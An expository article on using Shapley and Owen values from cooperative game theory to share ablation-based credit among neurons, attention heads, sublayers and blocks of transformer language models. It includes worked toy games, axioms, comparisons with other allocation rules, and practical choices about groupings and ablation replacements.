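# Owen values for neurons, attention heads and layers: sharing credit between groups of network components and within them

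## Network components, ablation and the Shapley value

The Owen value is a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who produce something together might divide it. It extends an older rule, the Shapley value, which treats every player as a separate individual. The Owen value instead takes players in groups, dividing the total among the groups and then each group's share among its members. Researchers face a similar problem when they divide credit among the parts of a neural network. Thousands of parts may contribute to a language model's correct answer, and those parts are already grouped, because engineers build the model from repeated units that contain smaller units. To use either rule on a network, a researcher needs a list of parts, a way to switch them off, and a number that measures how well the model performs with the remaining parts.

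### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of identically designed blocks. Each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) sublayer then transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised treating each token's vector as a channel shared by all the sublayers, called the residual stream. Every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier sublayers have added.

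Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out for block ℓ, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the block and $h_\ell$ is the stream as it leaves.

Both sublayers divide into smaller components. An attention sublayer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own pattern of which tokens to draw information from, and the sublayer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. An MLP sublayer contains neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream. *Weight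 Patching* (2026) therefore treats heads and single neurons alike, as units that each add their own term to the stream. There are far more neurons than heads. Elhage and colleagues estimate that a single MLP sublayer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

From here on, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off separately, whether a neuron, a head, a sublayer or a whole block.

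### Ablation, coalitions and the score

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that no longer carries its usual information, such as zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes zero ablation using gates, which makes the link to game theory easy to see. Each head and each MLP sublayer has a gate that multiplies its output by either 1 or 0. Setting a gate to 0 removes the component's output at every token position but leaves the learned weights unchanged.

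Each setting of the gates corresponds to a coalition, the set $S$ of components left intact in one run while the other players are ablated. The score $v(S)$ is the measured behaviour of the model when only the players in $S$ are intact, minus the same measurement when all players are ablated. The behaviour can be accuracy on a set of questions, the probability of the right next word, or anything else that comes out as a number. Because of the subtraction, the empty coalition always scores 0. The marginal contribution of component $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is the change in the score when a researcher restores $i$:

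$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Although components add their outputs to the stream, a component's marginal contribution to the score depends, sometimes drastically, on which other components are intact. Later components compute their outputs from the stream as earlier ones left it, so ablating a head in block 3 also changes what the heads and neurons in blocks 4 to 12 compute.

### What goes wrong with one ablation at a time

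The experiment that needs the least compute is to ablate each component in turn while leaving the rest intact. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces this method for heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of Google's language model BERT and found that most of them contributed very little. But a small drop in the score could mean either that the head does nothing useful or that another head does the same job and compensates for the loss.

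In a toy game with three heads, A, B and C, the score is 1 if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. So C is indispensable, and A and B are backups for each other.

The intact network scores 1. Ablating only A leaves the score at 1 because B is still there, and ablating only B leaves it at 1 because A is still there. Ablating only C lowers the score to 0. One-at-a-time ablation therefore gives A and B a credit of 0 and C a credit of 1. A researcher who trusted these results and deleted both A and B as useless heads would break the model.

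Something close to this happens in real models. A standard test case is indirect object identification, where the model must finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In GPT-2 small, certain heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and others seem to serve as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how much one of the known backups directly favours the right name over the wrong one. The figure was +0.07 in the intact model and rose to +0.21 with the primary name movers removed, while a randomly chosen comparison head stayed near zero.

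Researchers disagree about what this sort of compensation is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of the apparent repair comes from heads that already push against the favoured answer in the intact model, and push less when the heads they counteract are ablated. On either account, the drop after a single ablation understates what the ablated head was adding, so the dispute matters less for assigning credit.

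Single ablations can also overstate the heads' combined contribution. Suppose a task needs both A and C, and B does not exist. Ablating either head loses the full point, so the two effects sum to 2 although only 1 point can be lost. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found a similar pattern among heads that help a model continue repeated text. It separately ablated the five heads with the strongest repeat-matching attention, the other heads in their community, and the whole community. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the two partial effects summed to well over the effect of ablating the whole community.

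### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that takes every coalition into account. Start with all the players ablated and restore them one at a time in some order. Credit each player with the change in the score at the moment it comes back. Then average over all possible orders. For the three heads there are six:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
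|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

Both components in the backup pair, A and B, now get credit. A gets it only in the order C, A, B, where C has been added before A and B has not, and B gets it only in the order C, B, A.

Listing orders gets tedious quickly, and a second formula gives the same answer from coalitions alone. With $N$ for the set of all players and $n$ for their number, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

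$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. A makes a nonzero marginal contribution only to {C}, which has weight 1!·1!/3! = 1/6. C makes one to {A} and {B}, with weight 1/6 each, and to {A, B}, with weight 2!·0!/3! = 1/3. These weights sum to 2/3 for C.

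Why average over orders and not do something else? The usual defence is axiomatic. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions, which Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, list under these names:

- Efficiency: the players' values sum to $v(N)$, the score of the intact network.
- Symmetry: the labels on the players make no difference, so two players with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same value.
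- Null player: a player that never changes the score gets 0.
- Additivity: if one score is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values under those two.

Efficiency is the condition that single ablations lack, as the case of A and C without a backup showed. Additivity is useful in practice. If the score is an average over 500 prompts, a head's value is the average of its values on the individual prompts, so a researcher can see which prompts produced it. The axioms don't settle whether these are the numbers a researcher should want. When A and B count as two separate players, they get 1/3 between them, half as much as C, even though the task fails if both are removed, just as it does if C is removed.

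### From lesion studies to language models

The idea of applying the Shapley value to networks came from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes Shapley values from experiments that disable several elements at once. The paper tested the method on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivate brain tissue. Early versions of the method required full knowledge of the network's performance, or at least an approximation of it. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* addressed this limitation two years later.

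The clearest demonstration that single lesions mislead came later, from a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, produced it with an evolutionary algorithm. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. They lesioned each neuron and connection individually, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

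In the single-lesion tests, removing neuron 0, whose output stands for "no action", along with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect. Yet cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other cut. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that an input from another neuron raises neuron 0's activity, while the loop holds it down. Without the loop, the network chooses "no action" too often and the player freezes. Cutting the input as well restores normal play. The Shapley values reflected these effects. Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons, the loop had a high positive value, and the input had a large negative one, although cutting the input alone had made no particular difference.

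This is one tiny, evolved network, so it doesn't show how often such motifs occur in a large language model. Calling single lesions "biased" also assumes that the Shapley ranking is the right standard. But the traced mechanism is evidence that doesn't depend on that standard, and it supports the main point that lesioning every element, one at a time, still did not reveal how the network worked.

### Two reasons to group the players

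The first reason is the amount of computation, since every additional player doubles the number of coalitions. Three heads have 8 coalitions, twenty have about a million, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have roughly 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to run. Sampling orders at random makes the problem manageable, but it can still take a long time. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B (an expert is one of eight alternative MLPs in each block, of which the model uses two per token). With 1,000 sampled orders, the computation took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor. Treating each block as a single player leaves far fewer coalitions, only 4,096 for GPT-2 small's 12 blocks. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*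 (2021), made the same argument for grouping the input features of ordinary prediction models, where sorting 50 features into 5 groups reduces the number of coalitions by a factor of more than 10¹³.

The other reason is that researchers want to talk about large and small components at once, with numbers that agree. Dixit and colleagues averaged their experts' values within each layer and found that the first layer had by far the highest average, almost entirely because of one expert. Removing that expert produced a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, while removing the layer's other seven together made no significant difference. Researchers can move between levels by adding up or averaging the members' values, but, as Jullum and colleagues point out, such sums are not in general the Shapley values of the groups.

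In the three-head game, suppose A and B sit in the same sublayer and a researcher ablates or restores them only as a pair. The game then has two players, the pair and C, and the score is 1 only when both are intact, so by symmetry each gets 1/2. But the Shapley values of A and B as separate players sum to 1/3, so their total credit depends on whether a table lists heads or sublayers. The Owen value removes this discrepancy by first fixing the pair's total at 1/2 and then dividing it between A and B.

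## How the Owen value splits credit between groups and within them

Guillermo Owen introduced the value in 1977 for games in which players form unions before they bargain over what they produce. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze had studied such games three years earlier, but in their version each union divides only what it can earn alone. Owen let the unions bargain with one another first. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, quote an example of why players might join a union. Someone who has to check a deal with a spouse may get better terms because the other side has to convince two people.

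The Owen value can be calculated from a score $v(S)$ for each coalition $S$ and a grouping of the components, so it applies to attention heads even though they don't bargain as trade unions do. The researcher fixes the grouping before computing any credit, and each component belongs to exactly one group.

### Orders that keep each group together

The flat Shapley value, which treats every component as a separate player, averages over all orders of arrival. The Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one straight after another. In the three-head game, where the task needs C and either A or B, put A and B in one group and C in a group of its own. Four of the six orders qualify:

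| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/4** | **1/4** | **1/2** |

The two missing orders are A, C, B and B, C, A, in which C separates the pair. C earned the point in both, so its credit falls from the flat value of 2/3 to 1/2, while A and B each rise from 1/6 to 1/4.

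Shuffling the groups and then the members inside each group gives one of these orders at random. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, define the value this way for banks that want to know why a forecast of credit losses has changed. They warn that it is a different rule for allocating credit, not a faster way to compute the flat Shapley value. Of the roughly 10²⁵⁰ possible orders of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, only about 10¹¹³ keep the heads of each block together.

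### The double sum

The same value has a formula that uses coalitions instead of orders. Let the groups be $G_1, \dots, G_m$, let $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$ be the set of their labels, and let component $i$ belong to group $G_k$, which has $g_k$ members. Then

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \; \sum_{T \subseteq G_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|T|!\,(g_k-|T|-1)!}{g_k!} \, \bigl[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\bigr]$$

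Here $R$ is a set of groups other than $i$'s own, $Q_R$ is the set of all components in those groups, and $T$ is a set of other members of $i$'s group. The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ when the components in $Q_R$ and $T$ are intact and everything else is ablated.

Both fractions are Shapley weights, the first for the order of the groups and the second for the order of the members inside $i$'s group. We multiply them because the two shuffles are independent.

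Every coalition in the formula consists of whole groups plus, at most, part of $i$'s own group. When A and B are grouped, the formula leaves out C's marginal contribution to {A}, because {A} contains only one of the pair.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, write the terms out for three players grouped as two against one, which is the case here. For A there are two choices of $R$ (C's group is absent or present) and two of $T$ (B is absent or present), each with weight 1/2, so every product is 1/4:

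$$\mathrm{Ow}_A = \tfrac14\bigl[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac14\bigl[v(AB) - v(B)\bigr] + \tfrac14\bigl[v(AC) - v(C)\bigr] + \tfrac14\bigl[v(ABC) - v(BC)\bigr]$$

The third bracket is 1 and the rest are 0, so A's Owen value is 1/4. C is alone in its group, so its sum has two terms, each with weight 1/2. They are $v(C) - v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(ABC) - v(AB) = 1$, so C's Owen value is 1/2.

### The game between groups

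In the game between groups, each group acts as one player. The score for a set of groups $R$ is $v(Q_R)$, the score of the original game with exactly those groups intact. When A and B form one group and C forms another, this is the two-player game in which the pair and C get 1/2 each.

A and B's Owen values also sum to 1/2. In every game, the Owen values of a group's members sum to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups. In any order that keeps groups together, the members of $G_k$ arrive in a row. If the groups in $R$ arrived before them, the first member changes the score from $v(Q_R)$, each later member starts from the score the previous one left, and the last one brings it to $v(Q_R \cup G_k)$. The intermediate scores cancel when the members' contributions are added, leaving $v(Q_R \cup G_k) - v(Q_R)$, the marginal contribution of the whole group. Averaging this over the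 orders gives the group's Shapley value.

This property makes a table of scores for heads agree with a table of scores for blocks. Sussek and Heindorf (2026) rely on it in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* to explain predictions about networks that change over time. They score each event in such a network, then split that score among the event's features, so the features' Owen values add up to the event's score.

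The group's total is now fixed, but a member's share of it still needs a justification. One way to get it is to let part of the group stand in for the whole. Take a subset $T$ of $G_k$, ablate the group's other members, and replay the game between groups with $T$ in the group's place. The Shapley value that $T$ earns there is

$$w_k(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq M \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R \cup T) - v(Q_R)\bigr]$$

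Using $w_k$ as the score defines a new game whose only players are the members of $G_k$. The Owen value of $i$ is its Shapley value in this game.

In the stand-in game for the pair A and B, A gets 1/2 when it represents the pair alone, because neither A nor C contributes anything without the other. B alone also gets 1/2, and so does the full pair, since a backup adds nothing while the original is present. Whichever of A and B is added first therefore gets 1/2 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/4 over the two orders.

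Subtracting $w_k(T)$ from $w_k(T \cup \{i\})$ cancels the terms $v(Q_R)$ and leaves a weighted sum of the marginal contributions of $i$. Averaging these differences over $T$ with the Shapley weights for members of the group gives the same double sum as before.

### Five axioms

Owen proved that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, restate. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom carry over from the Shapley value. Two narrower conditions replace Shapley's symmetry axiom:

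- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group get the same value if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups get the same total if they make the same marginal contribution to every set of other groups in the game between groups.

These are enough to solve the three-head game without listing any orders. Efficiency fixes the total at 1. The pair and C are interchangeable as groups, so each gets 1/2. A and B are interchangeable within the pair, so each gets 1/4.

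The same reasoning works for every game, once the score is in small enough pieces. An interaction term $\lambda_T$ (economists call it a Harsanyi dividend) is the part of the score that appears only when every member of a set $T$ is intact. Its formula is

$$\lambda_T = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S)$$

and the score of any coalition is the sum of the interaction terms of all the sets inside it. The three-head game has three nonzero terms. The sets {A, C} and {B, C} have +1 each, because either pair earns the point. The set {A, B, C} has −1, because otherwise the intact network would score 2.

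Take a single interaction term and treat it as a game by itself, in which the score is $\lambda_T$ if all of $T$ is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside $T$ are null players and get nothing. The groups that have members in $T$ are interchangeable, and so are the members of $T$ who share a group. So the axioms leave no choice: divide $\lambda_T$ equally among the groups that $T$ touches, and divide each group's part equally among its members in $T$. By additivity, the value in the full game is the sum of these shares:

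$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\lambda_T}{m_T \, |G_k \cap T|}$$

where $m_T$ is the number of groups with at least one member in $T$. The flat Shapley value instead divides each term equally among all the members of $T$, whatever their groups. In the three-head game, this matters only for the −1. The flat value charges a third of it to each head. With A and B together, the Owen value charges 1/2 to C and 1/4 to each of A and B. That leaves A with 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, where the flat value leaves it with 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

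He and colleagues also discuss the null player out property, under which removing a null player from the game leaves every other player's value unchanged. This is convenient for networks because a group can contain a thousand dead neurons without gaining credit from them or diluting the credit of its live neurons.

The Owen value equals the flat Shapley value in every game under two groupings. If all the components are in one group, there are no other groups, so $R$ is always empty, its weight is 1, and the formula reduces to Shapley's formula for the members. If each component is its own group, $T$ is always empty and the formula reduces to Shapley's formula for the groups. Both groupings allow every order of the components.

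### Groups inside groups

A transformer has more than two levels, with sublayers between its blocks and its heads or neurons. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (Alonso-Meijide, Costa and colleagues, 2024) traces such hierarchies to Owen's 1977 paper. Winter developed a value for these hierarchies in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989), which includes the Shapley and Owen values as special cases.

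A hierarchy here is a sequence of groupings. It starts with every component alone and ends with all of them together, and each group at one level is a union of groups from the level below. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) gives the definition by orders: an order counts only if the members of every group, at every level, arrive without an outsider in between. For a transformer, this means shuffling the blocks, then shuffling the two sublayers inside each block, and then shuffling the heads or neurons inside each sublayer. (The order of restoration has nothing to do with the order of computation, so the last block may well come back first.)

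For example, suppose A and B are heads in the attention sublayer of one block, C is a neuron in the MLP sublayer of the same block, and D is a head in another block. The score is 1 if C, D and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise. Credit is split first between the blocks. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2, and D gets all of its block's share. The other block's 1/2 is split between its two sublayers, which are also both necessary, so each gets 1/4. C gets all of the MLP sublayer's share, and A and B split the attention sublayer's share into 1/8 each.

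If the researcher had used the sublayers as groups and left out the blocks, there would have been three indispensable groups, each with 1/3. Adding the blocks to the hierarchy therefore lowers the attention sublayer's total from 1/3 to 1/4. In general, a group's total depends on the levels above it, which determine how many other groups it shares credit with at each split. The levels below it only determine how that total is divided among its members. This is why the results are consistent at every level. Mei and Lin describe each parent's value as passing down to its children, whose values add up to it.

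### Other rules for dividing a group's credit

Some other two-level rules give the same values as the Owen value for the grouping AB against C. A better test is the grouping AC against B, which puts C with one of its two possible partners. The orders that keep A and C together are ACB, CAB, BAC and BCA. A earns the point only in CAB, and C earns it in the other three. B earns nothing because it arrives either before C or after the point has been won. The Owen values are therefore 1/4 for A, 0 for B and 3/4 for C.

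| Rule | AC against B: A, B, C | AB against C: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Owen value | 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Kamijo's two-step Shapley value | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Flat values rescaled to the group total | 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| Aumann-Drèze value | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |

A and C are both needed to score a point without B, but C gets three times as much credit as A because C could also have completed the task with B. This holds even though B is outside the group and gets no credit itself. In the stand-in game, if C alone represents the group, it can complete the task with B, so it earns 1/2. If A alone represents the group, it earns 0, because A and B achieve nothing without C. The full pair earns 1. So A contributes 0 if it arrives first and 1/2 if it arrives second, which averages to 1/4, while C contributes 1/2 or 1, which averages to 3/4.

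There is a quicker way to get the same number. C is a necessary player, which means the score is always 0 without it (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024, *Necessary players and values*). When a necessary player joins a coalition, its marginal contribution is the new coalition's entire score. Its Owen value is therefore a weighted average of the scores of the coalitions that contain it and split no other group. For C these are {C}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, with equal weights and scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the average is 3/4. *Necessary players and values* proves that the Owen value is the only value that has this averaging property and satisfies additivity and the null player axiom.

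B's value of 0 is harder to accept, because A does the same job in this game and gets 1/4. None of the five axioms forbids this, since A and B are in different groups and the groups are not interchangeable. B is redundant when A and C are both intact and useless when both are missing, so it is a null player in the game between groups. But it is not a null player in the original game, where it keeps the task working if only A fails. A researcher who concludes from an Owen value of 0 that a head can be removed would be making the same mistake as with single ablations.

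Calvo and Gutiérrez raise another objection to the Owen value. They argue that a change outside a union should affect all its members equally, as in a marriage "for better or for worse". The Owen value violates this principle. Without B, A and C need each other equally, so each gets 1/2. With B, the pair's total is still 1, but C gets 3/4 of it. That may well be unfair to spouses, but for attention heads the shift is useful because it shows that, with B in the network, the model still works without A but not without C.

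#### Kamijo's two-step Shapley value

The rule that Calvo and Gutiérrez prefer comes from Kamijo (2007), in *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure*. Each member first gets its Shapley value in the game that the group plays alone, with everything outside the group ablated. The group then compares its total in the game between groups, $\Phi_k$, with the score it reaches alone, and splits the difference equally:

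$$\psi_i = \mathrm{Sh}_i(G_k) + \frac{\Phi_k - v(G_k)}{g_k}$$

Here $\mathrm{Sh}_i(G_k)$ is the Shapley value of $i$ in the group's own game. With A and C in one group and B in the other, the pair scores 1 alone and is also worth 1 in the game between groups, so there is no difference to split between A and C. They are equally necessary inside the pair, so each gets 1/2.

That seems reasonable if the researcher wants to know how the pair works in isolation. But the equal split is a problem when the group depends on components outside it. In Kamijo's example, players 1 and 2 together score a point, and player 3 never changes anything. If 2 and 3 form a group, the Owen value gives 1/2 to player 1, 1/2 to player 2 and 0 to player 3. Kamijo's rule gives 1/4 each to players 2 and 3. He intends this as mutual aid between members of a group, which makes sense for people. In a network, it would credit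 a dead neuron because its neighbours are useful, and every additional dead neuron would reduce the credit of the live ones.

#### Rescaling the flat values

A researcher who already has flat Shapley values may be tempted to rescale them so that each group's values sum to the group's total. When A and C form one group and B another, the flat values of A and C are 1/6 and 2/3, which sum to 5/6. The pair's total is 1, so multiplying both values by 6/5 gives 0.2 for A and 0.8 for C. B's total is 0, so its factor is 0.

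This is close to the Owen value because rescaling each interaction term separately and adding up the results gives the Owen value exactly. But rescaling everything at once breaks additivity. For a score that averages over 500 prompts, rescaling the values on each prompt and then averaging them can give a different answer from averaging first and then rescaling. The scaling factor is also undefined when a group's flat values sum to 0 but its total is not 0.

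Rescaling can also erase real effects. Calvo and Gutiérrez describe a game that translates easily to attention heads. A main head scores 3 points alone. A helper head adds 1 point if the main head is intact, but a suppressor head cancels that point if it is also intact. If the helper and the suppressor form one group, they never change the score as a pair, so their total is 0, and both rescaling and Kamijo's rule give each of them 0. The Owen value gives the helper +1/4 and the suppressor −1/4, which is much more informative, since researchers have found heads in real models that push against the right answer.

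#### The Aumann-Drèze value

Aumann and Drèze's older rule uses only the first part of Kamijo's formula. Each member gets its Shapley value in the game that its own group plays alone, so a group's total is the score it reaches with everything else ablated. With groups AC and B, the rule distributes the full point, but with groups AB and C it distributes nothing, because neither group can score alone. The rule suits players who split up and act separately, but it fits transformers poorly because their blocks do nearly all their useful work in combination with other blocks.

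It also leaves out what economists call outside options, the deals a player could have made with somebody outside its group. Abe (2026), in *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions*, gives an example with two owners of left gloves and four owners of right gloves, where only a matching pair is worth anything. Two pairs have formed, and two right gloves are left over. The Aumann-Drèze value splits each pair's worth equally, even though the owner of a left glove could have paired with one of the leftover right gloves, while her partner had no spare left glove to pair with. A later rule by Wiese takes this into account and gives her 43/60 of the pair's worth. C is in a similar position in the pair AC, because it could have paired with B, while A has no alternative to C.

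#### The Banzhaf-Owen value

The Banzhaf-Owen value averages the same marginal contributions as Owen's double sum but weights them all equally. Each weight is the product of $1/2^{m-1}$ for the set of other groups and $1/2^{g_k-1}$ for the set of fellow members. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf-Owen values of a group's members may not add up to the group's own value in the game between groups.

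## Defining players, groups and a score on a transformer

Before computing an Owen value, a researcher has to decide which components are players, how to group them, what to replace an ablated component with, what to measure, and which prompts to measure it on.

### From blocks down to neurons

The obvious hierarchy follows the architecture:

| Level | Where it belongs | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
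| Block | model | 12 |
| Sublayer | block | 24 |
| Attention head | attention sublayer | 144 |
| MLP neuron | MLP sublayer | 36,864 |

A researcher can stop dividing the model at any level. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) stops at the 24 sublayers. The same tree fits models whose blocks are wired differently. In the Pythia models, for example, the two sublayers of a block run in parallel, so ablating the attention sublayer affects only later blocks, not the MLP beside it.

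Heads and MLP neurons are on separate branches of this tree, so no MLP neuron belongs to a head. Credit for the "neurons within a head" must therefore mean credit for the numbers the head itself computes. For each token, a head in GPT-2 small computes a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers, or channels. It compares queries with keys to determine which tokens to draw from, then averages the values of those tokens. Each of the 64 channels of that average multiplies a fixed vector, and the head adds the results to the stream.

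An output channel therefore works much like an MLP neuron, contributing one number times a fixed vector. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts the two in the same way, which gives GPT-2 small 9,216 channels in addition to its neurons. But a head's channels are a more arbitrary division, because a researcher can mix the 64 channels together and undo the mixing in the next set of weights without changing the head's output. An MLP's neurons don't allow this, because each one passes through a nonlinear function separately. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses single channels but also an alternative set of directions derived from the head's combined weights. The choice of set affects the credit for a single channel but not the head's total.

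Query and key channels are worse candidates for the members of a head, because setting them all to zero is not the same as ablating the head. Setting all 64 query channels to zero gives every token the same attention score, so the head spreads its attention evenly and still writes to the residual stream. Query and key channels can be players in a game about where the head attends, but their credits won't add up to the head's credit.

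#### Experts

Mixture-of-experts models need one more level, because each expert has its own neurons. A router selects a fixed number *k* of experts for each token, so ablating an expert can mean either removing its output when the router selects it or making the router select a replacement. These are different games, and a researcher should state which one the values describe.

*SHAPE* (2026) scores a combination of experts by how often the router picks exactly that combination, which avoids the problem because it requires no ablation. This saves many model runs, but it covers only combinations of *k* experts, while the Owen formula needs coalitions of many sizes. Also, the answer may not depend on a combination that the router picks often.

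#### Groups by function

Groups don't have to follow position. For indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, sorted 26 heads of GPT-2 small into seven classes:

- Duplicate token heads detect that a name has occurred before.
- Previous token heads and induction heads provide the same signal by another route.
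- S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, the subject.
- Name movers copy the remaining name to the output.
- Negative name movers push against the names they attend to.
- Backup name movers take over when the name movers are ablated.

*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) still uses the classes in this list to break down the heads' contributions.

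Functional classes cannot be nested inside blocks because they span more than one block. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, and the main name movers are in layers 9 and 10. A researcher can still build a hierarchy by putting the classes at the top and dividing each class by layer.

Functional groups depend on earlier experiments, which may not give a unique answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for the connections that let five Pythia models copy a repeated sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits (sets of connections that reproduce the behaviour). The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on the same kind of tokens, but further tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. Someone who groups components into "the circuit" and "the rest" could therefore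 get a different grouping from each search. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that most runs select.

#### Components outside the game

Some components may not be players. Wang and colleagues left every MLP intact while they studied the heads. In a side experiment, the model still did the task well after they ablated any single MLP except the first, but it failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. So the MLPs can matter even when they are left out of the game. When only the heads are players, their values measure what they add to a network whose MLPs all work.

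### What to put in place of an ablated component

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Later components may rely on a head's average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, so under zero ablation a head can receive credit just for supplying a constant.

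Mean ablation also requires choosing which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because ordinary prompts for the task all repeat a name and averaging over them would have preserved the repetition. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, which can replace the right information with wrong information. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of the first MLP at the last token with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. Across a set of similar factual prompts, the first MLP ranked ninth of the 24 sublayers under zero ablation and first under their own measure, which uses swaps like this one.

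The choice matters most when little of the network is left intact. Oskin compared the three replacements on a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, using components that a separate analysis had identified as important for each prediction:

| Replacement | Predictions that change when only these components are ablated | Predictions that survive when only these components are intact |
|---|---|---|
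| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

Oskin argues that zeroing does better in the last column for an irrelevant reason. Most of what the model writes pushes against the predicted token, and zeroing everything else removes that push. This is a bigger problem for Shapley and Owen values than for single ablations, because those values average over coalitions in which most players are missing.

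No choice of replacement value removes every component's contribution equally. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts replacements on a scale where +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt. The choice of replacement also affects the search for backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how well single ablations rank the known backups above other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablations scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.75 with means and 0.69 with resampled values. The paper's own method, which ablates heads in combination, scored at least 0.94 with every type of replacement tested.

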